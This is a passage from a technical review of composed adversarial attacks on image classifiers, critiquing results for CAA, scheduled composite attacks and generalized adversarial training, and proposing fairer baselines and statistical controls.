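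MultiTargeted did surprisingly poorly as a single attack. It lowered the accuracy of the network by Carmon and colleagues to 60.74%, using a listed 900 gradient evaluations. Xia and colleagues lowered it to 60.60% with 100 steps of ordinary margin-loss PGD, a ninth of the computation.

Croce and Hein's targeted PGD with the DLR loss is an even better comparison. It also runs 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes, for 900 gradient evaluations. By itself it lowered accuracy to 59.54%, while CAA's policy lowered it to 59.45%. The policy therefore broke 129 more images than the strongest attack in its own pool, but only nine more than a single attack from outside the pool that used about the same amount of computation.

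The implementation of MultiTargeted may have divided its 100 steps among the nine classes, leaving about 11 for each. This would explain the weak result, but it would also change the compute comparison, since CAA's chain would then have used 200 gradient evaluations and its strongest component 100.

FAB isn't in the pool either, and it was stronger than MultiTargeted on four of the seven networks. ODI-PGD was stronger on all seven, although it took more than three times as much computation. So CAA beat the strongest component available to it, but a tester who already has a well-tuned targeted attack should expect a much smaller gain.

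### Results on ImageNet and for l2

CAA's leads over AutoAttack are larger on ImageNet. The table also gives results for the l2 norm, where DDN is the only attack from CAA's pool that Mao and colleagues list separately. "AdvTrain" means standard adversarial training, AdvFree is a version of it that needs less computation, and FD adds layers that remove noise from the network's features.

| Norm and dataset | Network | DDN | AutoAttack | CAA, policy from CIFAR-10 | CAA, new search |
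|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, ImageNet | AdvTrain | – | 40.03% | 38.30% | 38.21% |
| l-infinity, ImageNet | FD | – | 21.54% | 19.41% | 19.27% |
| l2, ImageNet | AdvTrain | 38.1% | 36.3% | 35.18% | 35.07% |
| l2, ImageNet | AdvFree | 34.65% | 34.11% | 33.95% | 33.89% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | AdvTrain | 69.86% | 69.26% | 69.22% | 69.20% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | MMA | 66.21% | 66.09% | 65.98% | 65.95% |

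None of these tests includes the best single attack or the best ensemble, so they can't show whether the chain beat its strongest component. CAA beat DDN every time, but DDN may not be the strongest attack in the l2 pool.

Mao and colleagues say they evaluated policies on 1,000 ImageNet images, so every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.1%. The figure of 38.30% fits, but 40.03% and 38.21% do not. Some of the results must come from a different number of images, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same ones. If they weren't, the 1.73-point gap between 40.03% and 38.30% could easily be chance, because the standard error for an accuracy near 40% on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points.

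A larger gain on ImageNet is still plausible. Mao and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is a more complex task and that the attacks in the pool produce more varied adversarial examples on it. The number of classes probably matters too. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try nine target classes, which cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, so they can miss more adversarial examples on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues also got their largest average l-infinity gains on ImageNet, using ensembles that run every attack separately.

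### Do longer policies do better?

Mao and colleagues searched for policies of length one, two, three, five and seven, and found that longer policies were stronger in both norms. The effect was smaller for l2, where they think adding attacks does little more than add steps. The table shows the l-infinity policies up to length five. Magnitudes are 8/255 unless the table gives another value.

| Length | Policy | Gradient evaluations |
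|---|---|---|
| 1 | MultiTargeted (100 steps) | 900 |
| 2 | MultiTargeted (50), margin-loss PGD (100) | 550 |
| 3 | MultiTargeted (50), MultiTargeted (25), margin-loss PGD (125) | 800 |
| 5 | MultiTargeted (50), MultiTargeted (25), margin-loss PGD (100 steps, 6/255), PGD (25 steps, 2/255), FGSM (1/255) | 801 |

The policy of length two is the most interesting because it was stronger than MultiTargeted alone with about 40% less computation by Mao and colleagues' count, so extra computation can't explain the improvement. But the policy replaces half of MultiTargeted's steps with a different attack, so an ensemble of the same two attacks might have done just as well.

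In the policy of length five, the last three attacks have smaller and smaller magnitudes. They search close to the image that the earlier attacks produced, so they are more like final adjustments than new attacks. It's unclear whether they are useful. FGSM at 1/255 takes almost no computation, so a search that only weakly penalizes computation could keep it even if it broke no extra images.

The way CAA counts successes also favours longer chains. Because it keeps the intermediate images, adding an operation to the end of a fixed chain can never make the result worse. The test would be more informative if it counted only the final image or compared each chain with an ensemble of the same length.

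### Attacks on a network the attacker can't see

Chaining attacks helps even less in Mao and colleagues' black-box tests, where the attacker creates adversarial images on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and tries them on another.

| From → to | Best single attack | Ensemble | CAA | CAA's lead over the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → VGG16 | 64.75% | 63.93% | 63.85% | 0.08 points |
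| ResNet50 → Inception | 67.34% | 66.05% | 66.21% | −0.16 points |
| VGG16 → ResNet50 | 67.21% | 65.23% | 64.98% | 0.25 points |
| VGG16 → Inception | 63.42% | 61.33% | 60.81% | 0.52 points |
| Inception → ResNet50 | 65.29% | 64.98% | 64.38% | 0.60 points |
| Inception → VGG16 | 59.82% | 58.54% | 58.32% | 0.22 points |

The ensemble beat the best single attack by 1.3 points on average, and CAA beat the ensemble by only 0.25 points. Mao and colleagues highlight a drop of 3% when VGG16 is the source. Compared with the best single attack, the drops are 2.2 and 2.6 points, of which the ensemble accounts for 2.0 and 2.1.

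The number of attempts matters here too, because an ensemble of three attacks gives the attacker three pictures to try on the second network, while a single attack gives only one. A fairer baseline would run the best single attack three times from different random starts and try all three results.

Policies that CAA chose for their strength against one network may transfer poorly to others. In Liu and colleagues' transfer test, CAA's adversarial examples were weaker than AutoAttack's in all six pairings, by 2.2 points on average.

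### What would show that chaining or order helps?

Mao and colleagues conclude from the CIFAR-10 results that CAA is better than an ensemble, but the ensemble they compare it with doesn't use the same attacks as the CAA chain. The ensemble combines MultiTargeted, cross-entropy PGD and margin-loss PGD, while the chain runs MultiTargeted twice and has no cross-entropy PGD.

The step counts probably differ too. If all three attacks in the ensemble use multiples of 25 steps, up to 200, only two allocations fit the listed cost of 800. MultiTargeted has either 50 steps, with 350 split between the two PGD attacks, or 75 steps, with 125 split between them. In the second case, MultiTargeted has the same total number of steps as in the chain, but in one run instead of two. The 0.4-point difference could therefore come from the choice of attacks, the division of steps, the extra start, or the chaining.

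Choosing good attacks matters more than running several in sequence. The best of Mao and colleagues' 100 random policies was about two points weaker than MultiTargeted alone, so composing attacks is not enough by itself to beat a strong single attack.

Runs with the same total compute could distinguish between the explanations. The table uses CAA's three-operation l-infinity policy, with the operations numbered in order.

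| Run | Gradient evaluations | What comparing it with the chain would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chain 1→2→3, counting all three outputs | 800 | – |
| 1, 2 and 3 separately from the original picture | 800 | the effect of starting from an earlier output |
| The same chain in the other five orders | 800 each | the effect of order |
| MultiTargeted alone, with restarts | about 800 | the effect of mixing attacks |

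The second row is the most important control. It uses the same operations, steps and number of starts as the chain, but in three separate runs, and counts a success if any of them works. Every run should use the same overall limit and the same rule for random starts. If the chain breaks more images than the separate runs, starting from an earlier output helps. If it also beats the other five orders, its particular order helps.

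The tester would then apply the paired test to each comparison and repeat it with several random seeds. The search should not tune the chain more than it tunes the controls. For example, if it tries 420 chains but only 20 ensembles, the best chain has an unfair advantage.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity came closer to a fair test of chaining with an attack that switches from cross-entropy to DLR. It beat DLR alone on all 12 models in about the same running time, which is good evidence that a sequence can beat its strongest component within one norm limit. Comparing it with two shorter runs from the original picture, one with each loss, would show whether DLR has to start from the cross-entropy output or whether using both losses is enough.

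Mao and colleagues' results for targeted attacks, where the attacker has to produce a particular wrong label, suggest that chaining explains only part of CAA's usual advantage over PGD. Some of it probably comes from MultiTargeted, which tries each wrong class in turn. MultiTargeted doesn't work for targeted attacks, so Mao and colleagues removed it from the pool. On three networks, CAA then produced the chosen label for 10.45%, 7.54% and 6.59% of images, compared with 10.29%, 7.39% and 6.34% for PGD, which is about 2% to 4% more successes. In the ordinary setting, CAA fooled the same networks on 5% to 6% more images than PGD did.

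### Comparing chains with attacks that run separately

On the 13 CIFAR-10 defenses with published CAA results, AutoAE's fixed ensembles were stronger than CAA's separate policies on nine, equal on three and weaker on one. The differences average three images in 10,000 and never exceed nine.

CAA's lead over AutoAttack nearly disappears on these 13 defenses. It was stronger on seven, equal on four and weaker on two, with an average lead of 0.03 points. In Mao and colleagues' own tests of l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, policies searched separately for each defense had an average lead of 0.36 points. Only one of the 13 defenses, the network by Carmon and colleagues, was also in those tests. There seems to be little left for either method to find on the other 12.

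Liu and colleagues collected existing figures for CAA, so this comparison doesn't independently check CAA's white-box results. The two methods also used different amounts of computation. By Mao and colleagues' way of counting, AutoAE's l-infinity ensemble takes at least 3,657 gradient evaluations per image, more than four times as many as CAA's main policy. So separate attacks can match a chain when they have more computation, but a chain might still reach the same result with less.

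Scionis and colleagues also run every attack separately in their more recent ensembles, and they didn't test CAA. Their l-infinity ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of 13 new models at the usual limit, so searching over attacks and budgets doesn't reliably beat a good fixed ensemble under this norm.

Their ensembles also show why any comparison with a chain should include restarts. Restarts took up most of the query budget for l-infinity, and for l2 the greedy search used 4,000 of its 12,000 queries on restarts and 4,700 on targeted runs. Once the ensemble had a few different attacks, rerunning them from new starting points was often the best use of the remaining queries. Each later attack in a chain also starts from a new point, chosen by an earlier attack, so the chain has to beat random restarts before its success can be attributed to how those points were chosen.

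## Stronger attack or larger set of allowed changes?

Chains of colour changes, rotation and noise have no common norm limit, so their success could come from better search or from a larger set of allowed changes. The right baseline depends on how much of each change the attacker may use at once.

### Union, mixture and full composition

Suppose a tester allows rotation of up to ten degrees and pixel noise of up to 8/255. The rules could then give the attacker three different perturbation sets:

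- In the **union**, the attacker picks one kind of change for each picture, either rotation or noise, and may use all of its budget.
- In the **mixture**, the attacker may use both, but the shares of the two budgets must sum to one. A rotation of three degrees takes 30% of the rotation budget and leaves 70% of the noise budget, or 5.6/255.
- In the **full composition**, the attacker may rotate the picture by ten degrees and also add noise of 8/255.

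For changes that add a perturbation $r$ to the picture, with $S_1$ and $S_2$ as the two sets of allowed perturbations, the definitions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{union:} \quad & r \in S_1 \cup S_2 \\
\text{mixture:} \quad & r = r_1 + r_2, \quad r_1 \in \beta S_1,\ r_2 \in (1-\beta) S_2, \quad 0 \le \beta \le 1 \\
\text{full composition:} \quad & r = r_1 + r_2, \quad r_1 \in S_1,\ r_2 \in S_2
\end{aligned}$$

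The attacker may choose a different $\beta$ for each picture. The mixture contains the union because $\beta$ can be 0 or 1, and the full composition contains the mixture. An attack ensemble searches only the union, while the scheduled composite attack and CAA's unrestricted policies search full compositions.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier with two features computes the score $3x_1 + 4x_2 + b$ and is correct on some input as long as the score stays positive. The score starts at 1.0, and the table shows how far each attacker can lower it.

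| Attacker's options | Largest fall in the score | Score left |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity noise of 0.1 | 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.70 | 0.30 |
| l2 noise of 0.15 | 0.15 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Even mixture | 0.05 × 7 + 0.075 × 5 = 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Both in full | 0.70 + 0.75 = 1.45 | −0.45 |

The l-infinity attack lowers both features by 0.1. The l2 attack does best by lowering them in proportion to their weights, by 0.09 and 0.12. The effect of any mixture is a weighted average of the two attacks' effects, 0.70 and 0.75, so it can't exceed the larger one. Only the full composition changes the classifier's prediction.

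Both attacks are already optimal here, so that success can't come from better search. The full composition lowers the features by 0.19 and 0.22, a change that exceeds both limits. Doubling either limit alone has much the same effect. L-infinity noise of 0.2 lowers the score by 1.4, and l2 noise of 0.3 lowers it by 1.5.

A mixture can still contain inputs that neither attack could reach alone. If the l2 limit were 0.12, the change (0.11, 0.05) would break both limits, even though it is the average of (0.10, 0.10) and (0.12, 0), which each satisfy one of them. But for a linear classifier, these extra inputs are never worse than the worst input in the union.

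### When does mixing help?

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) introduced the mixture, which they call an affine attack. They prove that, for a linear classifier and any two $l_p$ norms, the error rate is the same under the mixture as under the union. This holds for any data distribution, and also for a model that is linear only within the two sets around each data point.

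Rotation behaves differently, even with a linear classifier. The proof treats a small rotation or shift as swapping one especially informative feature with another, and the spatial budget $N$ is the number of positions this feature can reach. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N = 49$.

Suppose an input has a score of 1.1, the full noise budget lowers it by 1, and the most damaging swap also lowers it by 1. Neither attack succeeds alone. But if the most damaging swap is with the nearest position, it needs a spatial budget of only 2 out of 49. That leaves 96% of the noise budget, so the mixture lowers the score by 1.96.

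Here, 4% of the spatial budget produces the full spatial effect, whereas with noise on a linear model, half the budget always produces half the effect. The theorem covers linear classifiers that give the informative feature the largest weight and all other features positive weights, on one artificial data distribution with $N > 2$. It guarantees a strictly higher error rate than the union gives, but sets no minimum for the difference.

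Non-linear models can also be weaker against a mixture of two norms. Tramèr and Boneh construct data with one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) about 98% of the time, and $d \ge 200$ weak features that are each slightly correlated with the label. The attacker may use l-infinity noise of $3/\sqrt{d}$ or an l1 change of 3. The l1 attack can flip the strong feature but can then change the weak ones only a little, while the l-infinity attack can shift all the weak features but barely changes the strong one. A classifier that uses the weak features and only the sign of the strong feature keeps at least 65% accuracy against the union of the two attacks.

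Under the mixture, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on this data. The attacker uses one third of the l1 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the l-infinity budget to cancel every weak feature's correlation with the label. The input then carries no information about the label.

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against two kinds of change and tested each on 1,000 images to see which case real networks resemble. The rotation attack could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

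| Dataset | Two kinds of change | Robust accuracy, union | Robust accuracy, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity noise; rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity noise; rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity noise; l1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

They read the last row as confirming that a mixture of norms is no stronger than the union. The difference is only 31 images in 1,000, but it would be significant in a paired test even if the two attacks had disagreed on 200 images. The networks may be slightly non-linear, or the alternating attack they built for the mixture may have found images in the union that the separate attacks missed.

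Extra search could also account for part of the rotation results. The mixture attack drew random rotations and shifts, ran a noise attack on each rotated picture, and kept the worst result, which gave the noise attack many new starting points. Still, the 21-point gap on MNIST is hard to attribute to restarts alone, since the separate noise attack already had 40 restarts.

### Two defenses that failed against chains

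Bird-or-Bicycle is a two-class image task from a contest that Brown and colleagues announced in 2018. Attackers may change a picture in any way, as long as people are still certain whether it shows a bird or a bicycle. Mao and colleagues attacked the contest's top two defenses, LLR and TRADESv2, using only its warm-up attacks at their original strengths, so that the defenses faced no unfamiliar operations.

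Each defense kept nearly 100% accuracy when Mao and colleagues ran the 17 corruptions, the rotation attack and SPSA noise separately. Accuracy fell to around zero when they chained these operations. All five chains they illustrate end with SPSA noise of up to 16/255, after two milder changes such as fog and zoom blur, contrast and fog, or fog twice.

Even if each of the 19 operations broke a different picture, an ensemble of them would succeed on only 7.6% of the 250 test pictures, far fewer than the chains did. The chains could combine fog with noise, which no single operation can, and they needed this larger perturbation set to succeed on most of these pictures.

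A plausible reason for the collapse is that fog and contrast changes weaken the signal while the noise limit stays the same. In the linear example without the constant $b$, if fog reduces every feature to 60% of its value, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.6. L-infinity noise that lowers the score by 0.7 then succeeds, although it would have failed without the fog.

Two controls would help to separate this effect from others. The first is a single thicker fog followed by noise, because running fog twice makes the fog thicker. The second is a white-box attack on the clean pictures, which might break some that SPSA, a black-box attack, did not. SPSA's failure on those pictures is weak evidence that no noise of 16/255 would work.

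### Five mild changes on CIFAR-10

Hsiung and colleagues report success rates for each semantic operation alone, which allows a more exact comparison. On the noise-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the rates are 19.3% for hue, 2.6% for saturation, 9.3% for rotation, 11.7% for brightness and 8.4% for contrast.

These rates add up to 51.3%. An ensemble would reach that figure only if no two operations broke the same picture. If the operations succeeded independently of each other, it would reach about 42%, and the true figure is probably lower than that because some pictures are easy for every attack to break. The chain with a learned order succeeds on 75.5%. So for at least 24 of every 100 pictures that the network first classified correctly, the chain succeeded where all five separate attacks failed.

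The same calculation works for the other networks. All figures in the table are attack success rates, and the sum of the rates for the five separate attacks is the most that an ensemble of them could achieve.

| Network | Best single operation | Sum of all five | Chain, random order | Chain, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended ResNet-50 | 14.4% | 28.7% | 37.4% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained ResNet-50 | 19.3% | 51.3% | 63.8% | 75.5% |
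| CIFAR-10, noise-trained WideResNet-34 (TRADES) | 23.0% | 70.2% | 80.4% | 90.5% |
| SVHN, noise-trained WideResNet-34 | 14.9% | 38.2% | 47.6% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 34.3% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet, noise-trained ResNet-50 | 39.9% | 91.9% | 77.6% | 85.6% |

On the last network, the sum is higher than the chain's success rate, so we can't rule out from these figures that an ensemble would do just as well. That is unlikely, because the five attacks would have to break almost entirely different pictures, but we would need their results on each picture to be sure.

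Hsiung and colleagues also added operations to the chain one at a time on the undefended ImageNet network. The table compares how many percentage points of accuracy each operation removes alone with how many it removes when added to the chain.

| Operation | Alone | When it joins the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Saturation | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Rotation | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| Brightness | 6.9 | 7.6 |
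| Contrast | 4.3 | 4.7 |

In an ensemble, an attack can never add more than it achieves alone. Here, every operation after the first added more than it achieved alone, although the differences for brightness and contrast are too small to mean much. The difference is clearest for rotation, which had about 50% more effect on pictures whose colours had already been changed than on unaltered ones.

In these comparisons, the chains beat an ensemble of the separate attacks as Hsiung and colleagues ran them, but the extra pictures may not account for the whole gap. Each separate attack's success rate is a lower bound, because the gradient search may have missed a hue or an angle that works. The chain may also have had more attempts, with up to five rounds of ten steps per operation.

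Checking this would take little compute, since each operation has a single parameter. A tester could try 100 evenly spaced values of each operation, which takes 500 forward passes per picture, and record every picture that the network misclassifies under any of them. The result would be very close to the true success rate of the union. Better search alone would explain the gap on the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network only if that rate rose from at most 51.3% to 75.5%.

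Nobody seems to have tried the mixture here. With equal shares, each operation in the chain would get a fifth of its budget: 36 degrees of hue, 2 degrees of rotation, 6% changes in saturation and contrast, and a brightness change of 0.04. If this chain still beat the union, the operations would be reinforcing one another. Otherwise, the 75.5% would more likely be due to the total amount of change.

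The comparison also depends on a good search of the full composition. With Hsiung and colleagues' joint optimisation, the same chain reached only 46.3%, which is too low to show that the chain beat the union.

### Do people still see the same thing?

A changed prediction on an adversarial example is an error only if the original label is still right. This is a safe assumption for most photographs under a small norm limit. Combining attacks makes it less safe, because several changes that are harmless separately may together hide the object.

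This can happen quickly with changes to brightness and contrast. Suppose the attacker multiplies every value by 1.3 and then adds 0.2, both within the allowed intervals. Every value above about 157 on the 0–255 scale becomes pure white, so a white bird against a pale sky could vanish. With a factor of 0.7 followed by a decrease of 0.2, every value below about 73 becomes black. Either operation alone can erase much less of the picture.

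The hue operation is allowed to shift colours all the way round the colour wheel. That hardly matters for CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs, or for house numbers. It matters more on ImageNet, which has separate classes for lemons and oranges and for many species of bird that people tell apart partly by colour. A blue goldfinch could reasonably pass for another bird. Hue is the strongest semantic operation on ImageNet, succeeding alone on 39.9% of pictures against the noise-trained network, and in some of those cases the network's new label may be reasonable for the recoloured picture.

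Chains can succeed without hue changes, though. Brightness, contrast and noise together succeeded on 78.0% of pictures against the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network.

Mao and colleagues rightly say that an unrestricted attack should count only if a group of human judges clearly agrees on what the picture shows. But they support their own chains only with sample pictures, and Hsiung and colleagues also show examples without reporting a human study. Samples can't show how often stacked fog and blur make a picture ambiguous. A proper check for Bird-or-Bicycle would be small. Three people judging all 250 test pictures under one chain would make 750 choices between two answers.

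If all the pictures from the separate attacks were valid, judges would have to reject about 32% of the chain's successful CIFAR-10 pictures as mislabeled before its success rate fell from 75.5% to 51.3%. A rejected picture wouldn't prove that the model was safe on that image, because the attack stops at its first success and a milder combination might also have worked.

Perceptual distance might replace human judges, or at least put noise, colour and rotation on a common scale. One such measure, LPIPS, runs the original and altered pictures through a neural network and compares the internal activations. A tester could set a single LPIPS limit and check whether a chain of operations beats the best single operation within it. Both attackers would then have the same perturbation set on that scale, and the chain would no longer have the advantage of a separate full budget for each operation.

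But the scale depends on the network that computes it, and equal distances don't guarantee equally recognisable pictures. Hsiung and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi had trained against changes of limited LPIPS distance. The learned chain of five semantic operations succeeded on 78.8% and 82.9% of pictures, slightly more than on the noise-trained network. The chain's pictures may have been outside the distance limit used in training, or the training may have been ineffective against these changes. LPIPS distances for the chain's pictures would help show which.

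### Was the norm-bounded test wrong?

Ordinary photographs vary in several ways at once. One taken at dusk with a tilted camera is darker, rotated and different in colour. A test that allows only one of these changes per image leaves out common pictures, so a full composition can be more realistic than a union. Tramèr and Boneh similarly argue that a determined attacker has no reason to use only one kind of change.

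To measure how a model copes with ordinary variation, a tester would draw the angle, hue and brightness at random, preferably from the range that real cameras produce, and report the average accuracy as well as the worst case. The worst case alone is not enough because the worst of thousands of combinations is not a typical photograph.

Hsiung and colleagues describe norm-bounded evaluations as potentially incomplete and biased. "Incomplete" is fair, but a chain of attacks that recolours and rotates images can't refute a claim of robustness to noise of 8/255. Tramèr and Boneh defend Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network on similar grounds. They think it was somewhat unfair of other researchers to describe its weakness under l1 and l2 attacks as overfitting, because the network does what its designers trained it to do.

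Mao and colleagues also criticize the two Bird-or-Bicycle defenses for overfitting. The criticism is stronger here because the contest's goal was robustness to any unambiguous picture. If human judges confirmed the labels, the chains would count as breaking the defenses under the contest's rules.

Norm-bounded results can be a misleading measure of general robustness. On CIFAR-10, the learned chain of five semantic operations succeeded on 75.5% of pictures against the noise-trained ResNet-50 and 53.6% against the undefended one. Brightness alone succeeded on 11.7% and 3.3%, respectively. Training against noise seems to have made the network more sensitive to changes that people barely notice.

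Tramèr and Boneh prove that some trade-offs of this kind are unavoidable on their artificial data. With 200 features and shifts of up to three pixels, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under l-infinity noise, and another can do the same under shifts. But they estimate numerically that any single classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least about 42.5%. They caution that such distributions are much simpler than real images. The theorem also doesn't cover changes in brightness or hue.

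### Do composed attacks rank defenses differently?

Hsiung and colleagues compared the rankings of the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench under AutoAttack and under composed attacks. The rank correlation was 0.36 when the composed attacks were applied in random order and 0.38 when the order was learned. They take these low values as evidence that robustness assessments need to cover more than norm-bounded noise.

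Ten models are too few to conclude much. A rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. An approximate 95% confidence interval around 0.38 runs from −0.3 to 0.8, so the true agreement could be strong or absent.

A bigger problem is that the rankings from the random and learned orders have a correlation of only 0.16. Two versions of one attack should rank the models similarly if they measure a stable property. Models moved by a root mean square of 3.7 places between the two rankings, compared with 4.1 for a random shuffle. Each composed attack's ranking agreed better with AutoAttack's than with that of the other composed attack. The composed rankings may therefore disagree with AutoAttack's mostly because they are noisy.

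Strong attacks can cause this by leaving models with too little accuracy to compare. Hsiung and colleagues give figures for three noise-trained WideResNet-34 networks, but not for the ten models in the ranking.

| Network | AutoAttack | Five semantic operations, learned order | All six, random order | All six, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.5% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| FAT | 51.5% | 9.8% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
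| AWP | 56.2% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

AWP and FAT differ by almost five points under AutoAttack. With all six operations and a learned order, the three networks are within 0.2 points of one another, about as much as one network's result varies between runs, so any ranking of them is close to random. The top ten networks on a leaderboard also have similar scores because they were selected for scoring high, which tends to lower the correlation with any other test.

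A better comparison would include dozens of models, from weak to strong, and use narrower intervals for each operation so that accuracy stays well above zero. It would also repeat each attack with new random seeds to measure how much its results vary between runs, because that variation limits how closely the results of two attacks can agree.

### What to report with a composed attack

A chain's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the perturbation set. The report should state whether the attacker may use a union, a mixture or a full composition, whether operations can repeat, and whether the attacker can choose their order. It should also give each operation's budget and any limit on the total change.

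The baseline should be an ensemble of the single operations at the same budgets, with as many gradient evaluations as the chain. This measures robustness to the union of the changes each operation allows on its own. A mixture is a useful second baseline because it lets the attacker combine operations without giving every operation its full budget. People should also judge a random sample of the successful images, and the report should include how often they still agree with the original label.

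The table applies this to the two main examples.

| | Bird-or-Bicycle | CIFAR-10, noise-trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Full composition, with repeats | Full composition of five operations, in any order |
| Budgets | Contest strengths, no overall limit | An interval for each operation, no overall limit |
| Best single operation | Close to 0% success | 19.3% success |
| Union | No figure, probably a few percent | No figure, between 19.3% and 51.3% |
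| Mixture | No test | No test |
| Full composition | Close to 100% success | 75.5% success |
| Label check | Sample pictures | Sample pictures |

Both groups could make a first estimate of the union without running new attacks. They already ran the single operations, so they would only have to count the pictures on which at least one operation succeeded.

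## Training and certifying models against composed changes

A network trained only against pixel noise loses almost all its accuracy under the full scheduled composite attack. Adversarial training, the standard defense against norm-bounded attacks, trains the network on attacked pictures. Hsiung and colleagues extend it to chains of operations and call the result generalized adversarial training (GAT).

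### How GAT works

GAT looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\pi,\,\delta}\ L\big(F_\theta(A_{\pi(6)}(\ldots A_{\pi(1)}(x)\ldots)),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the worst chain for a picture $x$, over all orders $\pi$ and all parameters $\delta$ within their intervals. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the network to make the loss small on the pictures these chains produce. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so GAT approximates it with the scheduled composite attack. One version of GAT shuffles the operations at random, and the other learns their order.

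During training, each operation gets seven gradient steps instead of the ten used in tests. One pass through all six operations takes 42 gradient evaluations per image, not counting the step that updates the network. Early stopping is off because otherwise the network would rarely be trained on the later operations in a chain.

Training from scratch on chains was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had already been trained against l-infinity noise. They also tried a loss with separate terms for clean accuracy and for keeping the outputs on clean and attacked pictures close together, but the simpler objective above gave more robust networks.

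Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 takes 16 hours on eight V100 graphics cards with random orders and 28 hours with learned ones. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which uses only random orders, takes about three days on 64 cards, or roughly 4,600 card-hours.

### Gains and losses

The table gives accuracies for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50.

| Test | Trained on noise only | GAT, random order | GAT, learned order |
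|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 87.0% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Hue alone | 70.8% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Rotation alone | 79.5% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Five semantic operations, learned order | 21.3% | 66.0% | 66.6% |
| All six operations, learned order | 3.7% | 18.8% | 21.8% |
| AutoAttack | 49.2% | 38.7% | 41.9% |

GAT helps most against the semantic chain, where accuracy triples. It lowers accuracy by about five points on clean pictures and by seven to ten under AutoAttack. The lower clean accuracy also explains the rotation result. Rotation fools the GAT networks on a smaller share of the pictures they classify correctly before rotation, but they classify fewer correctly at that stage.

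Even after this training, the operations reinforce one another. On the network trained with learned orders, the semantic chain removes 15.5 points of accuracy and AutoAttack removes 40.2. The full chain removes 60.3, more than the sum of the two.

Learning the order during training adds about three points under both the full chain and AutoAttack, and almost nothing under the semantic chain. It also takes 75% longer. Random-order training might close some of the gap if it also ran for 28 hours.

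The ImageNet results are less favourable. Accuracy under the full chain rises from 2.8% to 11.8%, but accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 28.9% to 20.9%. Of the ten two-operation chains that pair a semantic operation with noise, eight succeeded more often against GAT than against the noise-trained network, and only the two with hue succeeded less often. For saturation followed by noise, the success rate rose from 52.4% to 59.6%. These results don't support Hsiung and colleagues' description of GAT as robust to any combination of the operations. GAT seems to trade some protection against noise for protection against colour changes, so it does worse than the noise-trained network when noise causes most of the errors.

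### Does the training need a search?

Random colour changes and rotations take much less computation to produce than optimised ones. To test whether random changes were enough, Hsiung and colleagues applied semantic operations to the CIFAR-10 training pictures in random order and at random strengths, then ran ordinary adversarial training against noise on the altered pictures. This control uses a WideResNet-34, so the table compares it with other networks of that type.

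| Training | Clean | Five semantic operations | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (TRADES) | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Noise, on randomly altered pictures | 85.4% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
| GAT, random order | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| GAT, learned order | 83.2% | 66.7% | 21.9% |

Both chains here use a learned order. Training with random alterations achieves about two thirds of GAT's gain against the semantic chain and a little under half of its gain against the full chain, with no loss of clean accuracy. The starting point also matters, since training with random alterations from an undefended network gave only 28.5% accuracy under the semantic chain.

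Hsiung and colleagues conclude that both the gradient search and the learned order are essential. The last two rows don't support the claim about order, since learning it gains 1.8 points in one column and loses 1.1 in the other. The evidence for the gradient search is stronger, but the control also differs from GAT in using a set of altered pictures made in advance, while GAT makes new ones throughout training. A control that drew new random angles and colours for every batch would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the search.

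### Testing on operations left out of training

The composed tests use the same operations and intervals that GAT trained on, but the noise-trained networks in the comparison were not trained on five of the six operations. The rise from 3.7% to 21.8% therefore shows that training on a family of changes protects against that family. It is poor evidence of robustness to composed changes in general.

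The network may also have learned to defeat the attack's particular search, in which case a different search would find many more errors. Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss across the whole interval of each semantic operation for selected pictures, and the curves were lower and flatter for GAT than for the other networks. These plots are reassuring for single operations. For chains, they also tried joint optimisation and a grid search, but both were weaker than the attack used in training, so these results are little evidence of what a better search would find.

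The more important question is whether training also protects a model against chains that include an operation it was not trained on. A leave-one-out test would answer this by training on five operations and then attacking with chains that include the sixth. Six such runs with random orders would take less than 800 card-hours on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50.

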